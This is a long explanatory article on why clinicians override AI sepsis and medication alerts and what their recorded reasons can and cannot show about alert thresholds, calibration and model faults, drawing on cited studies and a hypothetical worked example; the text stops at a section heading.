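# Recording why clinicians override AI: what their reasons show about alert thresholds

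## How a risk score becomes an alert, and what happens when a clinician overrides it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a warning or recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to flag drug interactions, allergies and, increasingly, patients who may be about to deteriorate. Much of it appears as pop-up alerts in the electronic health record, the software that holds each patient's notes, test results and orders. An override is a clinician's decision not to follow the system's recommendation. Many systems then prompt the clinician to pick a reason from a short list (a coded reason, such as "no infection suspected") or type a few words (a free-text reason, such as "blood pressure always runs low"). The hospital stores the alerts, responses and reasons in an override log.

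If clinicians keep rejecting an alert and give similar reasons each time, the alert may be set wrongly. Their reasons may show what is wrong with the setting, depending on the steps that turn the patient's data into a pop-up.

### One sepsis alert, step by step

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that arises when the body responds abnormally to an infection. It affects an estimated 48.9 million people a year and kills about 11 million of them. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious.

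*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that two emergency departments in San Diego switched on in December 2022. Every hour, software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medications. A neural network called COMPOSER uses these to calculate a risk score for sepsis starting within the next four hours. A risk score is a model's estimate of the chance that a patient has or will develop a condition, usually from 0 to 1, though some vendors use 0 to 100.

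A risk score triggers an alert when it reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. The San Diego team chose theirs to reach a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that the system alerts for 80 of every 100 patients who have sepsis. In earlier tests, that threshold gave a positive predictive value of 20.1%, so about one alert in five was for a patient with sepsis. A lower threshold would raise the sensitivity but usually lower the positive predictive value.

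When a score passes the threshold, the software writes it into the patient's record along with the factors that contributed most, and an alert appears when a nurse next opens the chart. The nurse can choose "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately". The first choice silences the alert for that patient for 8 hours, and the other two silence it for 12 hours. In the first five months, the two departments had about 235 alerts a month. Nurses said they would notify a physician in more than half the cases and left 5.9% of alerts unanswered.

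Only one of the three answers, "no infection suspected", means that the nurse disagrees with the alert. A nurse who picks "treatment in progress" agrees that the patient may have sepsis but didn't need the alert. An analyst who counted both as overrides would combine false alarms with correct alarms that came too late to help.

The threshold also depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.20 will have the condition. If only 8 do, the model may still rank patients in the right order, but a threshold of 0.20 will flag people whose risk is much lower than 20%. Some scores are not probabilities. The second version of the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health records, gives every patient a number from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues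 (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher number means higher risk, but 25 does not mean a 25% chance.

Tuttle and colleagues tested that model at three hospitals around Boston while it ran silently, with no alerts shown to staff. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Per 1,000 hospital stays, 33 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 20 of them and missed 13, and it produced about 120 false alerts. With each stay counted once, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. When the team checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figure is probably closer to what a clinician on the ward would experience.

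### Four faults behind the same pop-up

A clinician sees an unhelpful alert as a box to dismiss, but at least four different faults can cause one, and they need different fixes.

The alert threshold may be too high or too low. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The threshold that picked up 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

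A cutoff can also become wrong over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, less than a month after its first Covid-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. The mix of patients had changed, and even accurate alerts can disrupt work when staff are stretched. A threshold misfire is an alert, or a missing alert, caused by a cutoff that is wrong for the patient, group or moment.

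A risk score can be less reliable for some groups of patients than for others. Tuttle and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 25, Epic's model flagged 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69, but also 32% of the patients that age who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged only 35% of sepsis cases and fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis. A separate cutoff may be right for the younger group, because the model ranked those patients well. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 87% of the time, though the group had only 54 cases. For the oldest group the figure was 75%, and no choice of cutoff can make up for that weaker ranking.

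An alert threshold can be wrong for a single patient. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, give the example of someone with severe heart failure whose blood pressure is always around 90/50, low enough to look like sepsis. They suggest letting a clinician set a different blood pressure limit for that patient indefinitely.

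A score can also be unreliable because inputs are missing. Epic advises against relying on its score in the first hour of care unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan, and the model offered no reliable warning for them at any threshold. COMPOSER instead labels patients with missing or unfamiliar data "indeterminate" and gives no prediction for them, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

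Medication alerts have the same fault. Dean Sittig, an informatics professor in Houston interviewed in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (Kusterbeck, 2023), mentions patients who have stopped taking a drug that is still on their list, and skin creams that set off interaction warnings meant for tablets. An input can also be present but misleading. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that routine respiratory treatments prompted about 15% of the sepsis alerts in one children's intensive care unit.

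Finally, a correct alert may still come too late or go to the wrong person. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. When the analysis included every prediction made before patients met the definition of sepsis, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 62% of the time. The figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than chance, when the analysis excluded predictions made after clinicians had ordered cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics or fluids. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis.

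*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the first version's alerts for patients with sepsis in two Houston county emergency departments came after onset. The second version does better: Wong and colleagues found that its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. Late alerts may be partly due to how developers define onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the formal onset time. An alert that comes before formal onset can therefore still come after clinicians would have started treatment.

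An alert can reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert meant for admitting staff that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

| Fault | Repair | A reason that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff in the wrong place | Move the threshold | "Risk too low to act on" |
| Score wrong for one group | Retrain or recalibrate the model; sometimes a separate threshold | "Blood pressure is always low" |
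| Missing or misleading input | Supply or correct the data | "Stopped this drug in March" |
| Late or misdirected alert | Change the timing or the recipient | "Already on antibiotics", "Not my patient" |

The reasons in the table are invented and are more informative than those clinicians usually give. A clinician who ticks "not clinically relevant" could have encountered any of the four faults.

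### Why override rates are hard to read

Hospitals often measure how frequently clinicians override alerts without examining their reasons. The best-known figures come from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies that found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. All 23 studies concerned alerts on medication orders, and their most recent data are from 2017, so the range does not describe override rates for today's AI alerts.

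When a clinician overrides an alert, the alert may have been bad, or it may have been good and the clinician ignored it. Most of the studies tried to distinguish these cases by having experts review the patient's chart and judge whether the override was right. One of them, a 2014 study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, shows that the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, but the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

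In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues summarise, actual or potential adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. Poly and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for triggering alerts as one of two ways to reduce the burden on clinicians. An override rate alone cannot justify raising the threshold, because doing so for the kidney alerts could remove warnings that the reviewers thought clinicians should have heeded.

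The San Diego data contain the same ambiguity. Boussina and colleagues estimated the time from arrival to antibiotics for patients who turned out to have sepsis. For a typical 80-year-old man, it was 14.5 hours if the nurse had answered "no infection suspected" and 7.7 hours if the nurse had promised to notify a physician. The "no infection" answers for these patients were wrong in hindsight, but signs of infection may not have been visible when the nurses gave them.

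It is not clear which responses should count as overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on an alert that advised primary care physicians about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The physicians overrode 742 of its 1,243 firings, or 59.6%. In 650 of those cases, the coded reason was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so they seem to have taken the alert seriously rather than rejected it. Disagreement was easier to find in the 98 free-text comments, where some physicians objected to the advice and others wrote that the matter was another doctor's responsibility.

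Alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many unhelpful alerts, can also lead clinicians to override useful ones. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 staff at a Boston hospital, and clinicians described losing trust after repeated false alarms and then dismissing most alerts, good or bad. About 430 other people did not answer the invitation, so strongly dissatisfied staff may be overrepresented. If these accounts are right, the override rate for one alert partly depends on the quality of the others on the same screen. Some teams lower an alert's sensitivity to avoid this fatigue. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes a tool whose developers had seen clinicians disengage from an earlier one that produced too many false positives. For the new tool, they chose a cutoff of 0.05 and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, below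 their 80% target.

Hospitals also disagree on what counts as a bad override rate. Sittig puts the rate for most decision support above 90% and thinks clinicians have good reason to override, because designers configure alerts to miss as little as possible. A member of the information systems team in Khan and Schnipper's study considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. That team usually reviewed only alerts with an acceptance rate of 1% or less.

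### Fixed rules and learned models

Most of what researchers know about override reasons comes from fixed-rule alerts. A person writes the rule for these alerts, such as "show a warning if the clinician orders drug B for a patient taking drug A." A learned model instead derives its weights from past patient records. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, combines 66 features through an ensemble of decision trees.

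Override reasons are easier to act on when an alert comes from a fixed rule than when it comes from a learned model. "Patient has already tolerated this combination" contradicts the premise of a drug interaction rule, and a pharmacist who reads it fifty times knows which rule to review. "No infection suspected" contradicts a learned model's output but doesn't identify a problem with any of the 66 features or the threshold. Displaying the main contributing factors, as the San Diego alert does, gives the clinician something more specific to dispute.

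Most of the evidence concerns fixed rules, partly because they came first. Poly and colleagues' review covers research from 2000 onwards, while learned models were only beginning to replace simple clinical rules for sepsis around 2021. The setting probably matters too. A medication alert interrupts an order, which the software can hold until the clinician gives a reason. A sepsis alert often appears when someone opens a chart, so there is no order to hold. Use is shifting towards learned models, however. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were running the second version of its sepsis model by August 2025.

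Hospitals with such models will collect override reasons whether or not anyone has established how useful they are. Before acting on these reasons, a hospital needs to know whether they can distinguish a misplaced cutoff from a bad score, a missing input or a late alert. It also needs to know whether reasons from busy and sometimes fatigued clinicians do this reliably enough to justify moving a threshold or retraining a model.

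## What overrides can and cannot show about a threshold in theory

Judging whether a threshold is wrong requires knowing what it is for. According to decision theory, the software should alert when the expected benefit of acting on the alert exceeds the expected harm. That rule yields a formula for the threshold, which shows why an override is hard to interpret.

### The harm ratio

Take a patient whose chance of having sepsis is p. If the patient does have sepsis, an alert brings earlier treatment, with a benefit B. If not, the alert does some harm H: a nurse's time, extra blood tests, perhaps needless antibiotics. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

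p / (1 − p) = H / B

and the p that solves this equation is the right threshold. For a cutoff of 0.20, the left side is 0.20/0.80, or one quarter. A hospital that alerts at 0.20 is therefore treating one true alert as worth four false alarms, whether or not anyone there has thought of it that way.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used this relationship to build a method for comparing prediction models. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. He must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If his threshold were 50%, he would be treating the two as equally bad, which few men would do. The method scores a model by its net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the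 number of false positives multiplied by p/(1 − p), all divided by the number of patients, where p is the threshold. The decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds.

The harms have to come from outside the dataset. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They estimate that severe illness or death follows in 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected cancers and 5% of unnecessary operations. The benefit of detecting a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The cutoff that makes the fewest errors on the same patients is 31%. Using it instead lowers the sensitivity from 98% to 88%, and makes sense only if a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation. Wynants and colleagues also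 argue that no threshold is right everywhere. Where waiting lists are long, for example, a false positive does more harm because it delays someone else's care.

Hospitals often choose cutoffs in other ways. The San Diego team started from a target sensitivity. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes the PREDICT programme, which shows clinicians the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds and lets them choose. One option is the cutoff with the best Youden's index, which adds the sensitivity to the share of healthy patients for whom the model correctly gives no alert. Wynants and colleagues cite it as a purely statistical criterion that may suit a dataset but not a clinic. PREDICT at least lets clinicians weigh the workload, though their view of the harms stays implicit.

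The formula also requires a probability, and Epic's score is not one. Before applying the formula, a hospital using the recommended cutoff of 25 would have to find out what fraction of its patients with scores near 25 turn out to have sepsis.

Clinicians may override an alert because they have their own estimate of the risk and their own view of the harms. Suppose the score is 0.25. One physician thinks 25% is about right but considers a true alert worth only two false alarms. She would act only when the risk reached one in three, so she overrides. Another accepts the four-to-one ratio but has examined the patient and puts the risk at 5%, so he overrides too. The first physician disagrees with the threshold and the second with the score. Without stated reasons, their overrides look identical in the log. The San Diego form had an answer that suited the second physician ("no infection suspected")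 but none that suited the first.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital uses an alert threshold of 0.20 for sepsis risk scores. Over some months it has 1,000 alerts, each for a different patient, and it later determines which of these patients had sepsis.

| Risk score | Alerts | Patients with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 500 | 64 | 13% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 300 | 105 | 35% |
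| Above 0.50 | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| All alerts | 1,000 | 299 | 30% |

The overall positive predictive value is 30%, above the 20% that a four-to-one harm ratio requires. That isn't enough to justify leaving the threshold alone, because the ratio applies to the patients nearest the cutoff, whose alerts a small change would add or remove. In the lowest band, only 13% had sepsis, although their scores implied 20% to 30%.

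Clinicians overrode 400 of the 500 alerts in that band. They gave "abnormal result explained by chronic condition" 150 times, "no infection suspected" 150 times, "already treating" 40 times and other reasons 60 times. The 150 answers about chronic conditions suggest checking those patients' charts before raising the cutoff to 0.30, which would be the obvious repair based on the override rate alone. An analyst opens the charts and finds that many of the patients are on dialysis.

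A real model could plausibly have this weakness. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear, rises when they fail, so a high level often counts as a sign of organ damage in sepsis models. But in people on dialysis it is always high. *Sepsis in end-stage renal disease patients* reports an average creatinine level of 415 micromoles per litre in intensive care patients who had both sepsis and end-stage kidney disease, against 140 in other patients with sepsis.

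The analyst now counts outcomes among the 500 patients in the lowest band. Of the 200 on dialysis, 4 (2%) had sepsis, compared with 60 (20%) of the other 300. Even allowing for chance, the true rate in the dialysis group is unlikely to be much above 5%. The model therefore greatly overestimates the risk for dialysis patients, though its estimates for the rest are roughly right.

The hospital could raise the cutoff to 0.30 for everyone or remove only the dialysis alerts in the lowest band. The last column below gives the net benefit at four false alarms per true alert, counted in true alerts and not divided by the number of patients.

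| Choice | Alerts | True | False | Share true | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep 0.20 for everyone | 1,000 | 299 | 701 | 30% | 123.75 |
| Raise to 0.30 for everyone | 500 | 235 | 265 | 47% | 168.75 |
| Remove dialysis alerts from 0.20 to 0.30 | 800 | 295 | 505 | 37% | 168.75 |

Both repairs are better than doing nothing, and they tie exactly. They differ only in whether to alert for the 300 patients who are not on dialysis. With the hospital's current weighting, those alerts do as much harm as good because 20% of them are true. If a true alert is instead worth nine false alarms, removing only the dialysis alerts is better, by 239 to 206. If it is worth three, raising the cutoff is better, by 147 to 127. So although raising the cutoff gives a higher positive predictive value, 47% against 37%, that doesn't show that it is the better repair. It also gives up 64 true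 alerts, while removing only the dialysis alerts gives up 4.

The 40 "already treating" answers could also change the result. B is the benefit of the alert, and an alert about a patient already on antibiotics has little or none. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 40 answers concerned patients who had sepsis and were not on dialysis. Counting those alerts as false alarms lowers the net benefit of the second repair to 118.75 and leaves the first at 168.75. Without the clinicians' reasons, a table of scores and diagnoses would have listed all 40 as successes.

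The reasons led the analyst to check the dialysis group, but the outcomes were needed to show that the score was wrong for it. If 40 of the 200 dialysis patients had had sepsis, clinicians might have given the same reasons, because the creatinine would have looked just as familiar, and they could easily have been wrong. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic Particularities of Sepsis in Hemodialysis Patients* reports that fever, a raised white cell count and low blood pressure are often muted in these patients, who may instead be confused or vaguely tired. Because sepsis is hard to recognise in this group, clinicians' impressions are a poor basis for silencing the alerts.

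### Cases below the cutoff

Clinicians can override only the alerts they receive. Suppose another 9,000 patients at the invented hospital had no alert, and 90 of them had sepsis. The sensitivity would then be 299 out of 389, or 77%. With 30 such cases it would be 91%, and with 300 it would be 50%. The override log would be the same in all three situations.

Override logs can therefore support a case for fewer alerts, but hardly ever for more. A hospital that adjusted its cutoff using overrides alone would tend to raise it, and would miss a few more patients each time.

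A missed case does not prove that the cutoff is too high, though. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 patients scored between 0.10 and 0.20, and that 60 of them had sepsis. Lowering the cutoff to 0.10 would catch those 60 but add 940 false alarms. If four false alarms do as much harm as one true alert does good, the 940 would cancel out the benefit of 235 true alerts, and the hospital would gain only 60. It would be right to keep its cutoff, even if a sensitivity of 77% is uncomfortably low, and to look for a model that ranks patients better. To decide whether to lower the cutoff, the hospital needs to know how common sepsis is among patients who score just below it.

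One way to find out is to review a random sample of charts from patients who had no alert, but such samples contain very few cases. With 90 cases among 9,000 patients, a sample of 300 would contain three on average, and about one sample in 20 would contain none. A team would estimate the sensitivity at 91% if it found one case and at 62% if it found six.

Nguyen, Mwakalindile and colleagues (2014), in *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, faced this problem at a hospital in Alabama. They tested a fixed-rule sepsis alert for three months without showing it to clinicians. The rule flagged 795 patients, and chart review confirmed sepsis in 355 of them. Reviewing the other 18,000 or so records was impractical, so the team reviewed 300 chosen at random and found no sepsis.

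The 95% confidence interval allowed for a miss rate of up to 1.2%, or roughly 200 missed patients. Sensitivity could then have been anywhere from about 62% to 100%, and the team was right not to calculate it. The definition of sepsis was also a problem, and a larger sample would not fix it. To count as having sepsis, a patient needed an infection plus the same abnormal vital signs and laboratory results that triggered the alert, so someone who had sepsis without meeting those criteria could not appear as a missed case. The sample had 27 patients with urinary infections and 25 with respiratory ones, and none of them could count as a miss unless the software had failed to apply its own rule.

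Statisticians call the general problem verification bias, which arises when researchers establish the true diagnosis mostly for patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among those who had biopsies, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If cancer was equally common in people with the same scan result who had no biopsy, there were about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan's sensitivity was only 57%.

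The correction is sound in principle but very unstable when there are few missed cases. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people with a mediocre test, whose true ranking accuracy was 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one person in ten had the definitive test, the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58, which is nearly useless, to 0.86, which is very good.

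A hospital can find more cases in the same number of charts by choosing which score bands to sample. In the invented example, 300 charts drawn from the 0.10 to 0.20 band, which matters most for the cutoff, would contain about 18 cases instead of three. The hospital would still need a smaller sample from lower scores to estimate overall sensitivity, and would need to weight each sample by the number of patients it represents. It must choose charts at random within each band because the standard corrections assume that only the test result influenced who was checked. Charts pulled after a death or a complaint violate that assumption.

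### Silent alerts

A silent alert is one that the software calculates and stores but does not show to clinicians, like the ones in Alabama. A hospital that alerts at 0.20 can run silent alerts at 0.10 to learn how many more alerts the lower threshold would produce, and for which patients, without interrupting anybody. Silent alerts also can't influence the outcome. A visible alert may prompt antibiotics that prevent organ failure, which then makes the alert look false. This is one form of feedback loop, in which a model's output changes care and therefore the data the hospital later uses to judge the model.

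A hospital can also run one model silently while another is live. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied did this when they switched to the second version of Epic's model and kept the first running in the background. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the old version and 13% to 26% for the new one. Raising the old version's threshold could not have closed that gap without missing more cases. A study of overrides would not have measured the gap.

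Wong and colleagues avoided the shortage of reviewed charts by identifying sepsis automatically from every patient's record, which gave them outcomes for patients on both sides of the cutoff. But their definition required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient counted as a case only if a clinician had at some point suspected an infection. Patients whom both the model and the staff overlooked would not count as missed cases, and only a reviewer reading the chart afresh has a chance of finding them.

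Silent testing can reveal much larger faults than a misplaced threshold. *The silent trial* describes a model whose ranking accuracy was 0.90 on past records but fell to 0.50, no better than a coin toss, on live data. After its developers dealt with changes in the data and added clinically relevant inputs, it reached 0.85 in a first silent trial and 0.91 in a second. If the first version had been put into use, clinicians would probably have overridden it often, and a hospital might have wasted months adjusting the threshold of a model that could not rank patients.

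The value of a silent trial's results depends on the quality of the outcome data they are compared with. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as positive predictive value, but far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition. There is also no agreed way to run these trials, which Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes as concerning.

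Clinicians don't see silent alerts, so these alerts also produce no overrides or reasons. To get clinicians' views on patients below the threshold, a hospital could show them a small random share of those alerts. In the invented example, showing one in ten of the alerts between 0.10 and 0.20 would add 100 interruptions, about six of them for patients with sepsis. This is a modest burden, and it would provide the only direct evidence of how clinicians would respond to a lower threshold.

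### Testing whether clinicians know something the model does not

Above the cutoff, comparing sepsis rates among accepted and overridden alerts with similar scores can show whether clinicians override at random. In the lowest band of the invented example, clinicians accepted 100 alerts and overrode 400, and 64 of the 500 patients had sepsis. If clinicians had overridden at random, about 13 of those 64 patients would be among the accepted alerts. If 40 were, clinicians would clearly be picking out the sicker patients from a group the model scored similarly.

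In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a formal test and applied it to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with acute bleeding in the gut. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or would die within 30 days. For patients who went home, they also counted readmission within 30 days as a bad outcome.

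The physicians did poorly on simple accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. Admitting only those who scored above 7 would have raised that to 79%, but would have missed about a quarter of the patients who needed admission. A hospital might conclude from the accuracy figures that the physicians' judgement added nothing.

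The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts, so any model using only those facts would give both the same prediction. It then randomly swaps the two physicians' decisions in each pair, many times over, and counts the errors after each round. Swapping would usually increase the errors if the physicians had information beyond the nine facts, and would make little difference if they didn't.

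A swap can change the error count only when exactly one patient in the pair went home and exactly one had a bad outcome. Of 1,000 identical pairs, 44 met both conditions. In 42 of those, the physicians had admitted the patient who later had the bad outcome and sent the other home. Chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand tries. The physicians were over-cautious on average, but they had information that the score lacked. It may have been whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not among the nine facts.

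This matters for thresholds because clinicians can be worse than a model overall and still be right to disagree with it about particular patients, and an override rate doesn't separate the two. The evidence comes from only 44 pairs and one health system, but its direction is hard to doubt.

Finding identical patients is feasible with nine coarse facts but practically impossible with the 66 features of Epic's current sepsis model. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) instead groups patients whom a chosen family of models cannot usefully tell apart. The simplest version groups patients with the same score. Using the same bleeding data, the paper found that physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within most score groups, including those just above and just below the recommended cutoff for admission.

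What the test can detect depends on how patients are grouped. In the invented hospital, dialysis status is in the record, so a clinician who overrides because of it is using information that was available to the model. Comparing patients with the same score would detect this, because the model has failed to use the information properly, but comparing patients with identical records would not. A hospital looking for any fault near its cutoff should therefore start by comparing patients with the same score. If the effect then vanishes among patients with similar records, retraining on the existing data may be enough. If it persists, clinicians are probably using information that isn't in the record.

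The gain from consulting physicians was uneven. Adding their decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be chance, but in one of the seven groups their judgement helped a good deal. Consulting physicians only in that group and following a fixed rule in the other six would have cut the false positive rate from 77% to 54%, while lowering sensitivity from 99.7% to 97.4%. Alur and colleagues warn that this sensitivity may not be acceptable, because guidelines recommend at least 99%. The invented example has the same pattern. Adding dialysis status to the model would lower its squared error in the lowest band by only 7%, but would let the hospital spare 196 patients a false alarm.

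The test can establish that clinicians know something, but it can't say what. Reasons are useful here. "On warfarin", typed often enough by physicians whose decisions pass the test, names an input that the model lacks. The 2024 paper shows mathematically that feedback of any form, including free text, can improve predictions within a group of patients whom the models cannot separate. Someone first has to turn the text into a calibrated estimate of risk, g. Its squared error is then lower than that of any model in the family by at least

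4 × Cov(Y, g)²

apart from a small allowance for approximation. Y is 1 for patients who have the condition and 0 for the rest, and Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the outcome and the estimate rise and fall together. When the text has no bearing on the outcome, the covariance is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. The paper proves this result but does not try it on real comments; its experiment used only the decisions to admit or discharge.

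A hospital could run a similar check on coded reasons by comparing the rate of sepsis after each reason, such as "chronic condition" or "no infection suspected", among patients with similar scores. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the codes carry information about risk. If the rates are all the same, the codes don't help identify the patients the model has misjudged, even if each reason looks sensible. Clinicians may have been mistaken, or may have ticked the most convenient box.

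Two problems limit how far the bleeding study's method applies to an override log. First, the physicians in that study made a decision about every patient, whatever the score, so the researchers could compare decisions on both sides of the cutoff. An override log has decisions on only one side. Second, Alur and colleagues assume that the decision does not affect the outcome. This was partly defensible in their study because a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. The assumption is weaker for sepsis. If a nurse dismisses an alert, the patient may get antibiotics later and become sicker as a result, which makes the override look worse than it was when the nurse made it. If the nurse accepts the alert, the patient may be treated early enough never to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert is then counted as a false alarm even though the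 nurse was right to accept it.

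## How systems ask for a reason: surveys of forms and proposed standards

Clinicians can report a misplaced threshold only if the form gives them a way to. Hospitals and software vendors have mostly written their own lists of reasons, and researchers have studied the lists for medication alerts most.

### 177 reasons at ten sites

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers alerts from ten American health organisations in 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of about 3.1 million drug interaction alerts and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides. Together, the sites' lists contained 177 different reasons. Two sites offered three reasons each, and another offered 100.

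The team sorted the reasons into 12 categories.

| Category | Share of reasons given | Sites offering it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will monitor or take precautions | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 20.5% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18.2% | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | 5.9% | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | 5.1% | 3 |
| Not related to drug interactions | 4.2% | 7 |
| Not the recipient's responsibility | 2.6% | 4 |
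| Not ordering a medication | 2.6% | 2 |
| Agreement, though alert was overridden | 0.6% | 3 |
| See comments | 0.4% | 3 |
| Order is urgent | 0.3% | 4 |
| Error in data | 0.1% | 2 |

Each reason's share depends heavily on which options each site offered. Only two sites had an option for wrong data, so its 0.1% share is a poor guide to how often wrong data caused an alert. Two sites required a reason for every override and supplied 76% of the reasons in the table. One of them alone supplied 66%, so the ranking may largely reflect that site's list.

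The categories are also too broad to identify a fault. "Not clinically significant" covers 22 different reasons, including "Inaccurate warning", "Low risk", "Does not apply to patient" and "Evidence regarding alert is inconclusive". A clinician who chose "Low risk" may have wanted a higher threshold, while one who chose "Does not apply to patient" may have noticed an outdated medication list.

Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Some sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, so clinicians there could explain an interaction override with "Barrett's esophagus" or "Patient is NOT pregnant". Some of these sites said their software allowed only one list, and others had never set up separate ones. Clinicians chose irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times, which is good evidence that some of them were not reading the options.

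Wright and colleagues recommend offering a small number of accurate reasons tailored to the exact drug pair. The differences Poly and colleagues found between alert types support this. For example, "low risk of cross-sensitivity" is a common reason for overriding allergy alerts but would make no sense for a dose alert.

Most of the survey's other advice concerns the alert itself. Software should take relevant test results into account and interrupt clinicians only for severe interactions. Clinicians should be able to order monitoring or stop an existing drug from within the alert. Selecting "will monitor" usually only records an intention, and the clinician has to remember to order the monitoring separately. The team that maintains the alerts should also read and reply to clinicians' feedback. The advice is sensible, but the survey did not test whether following it makes the reasons more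 accurate.

### A common list of reasons

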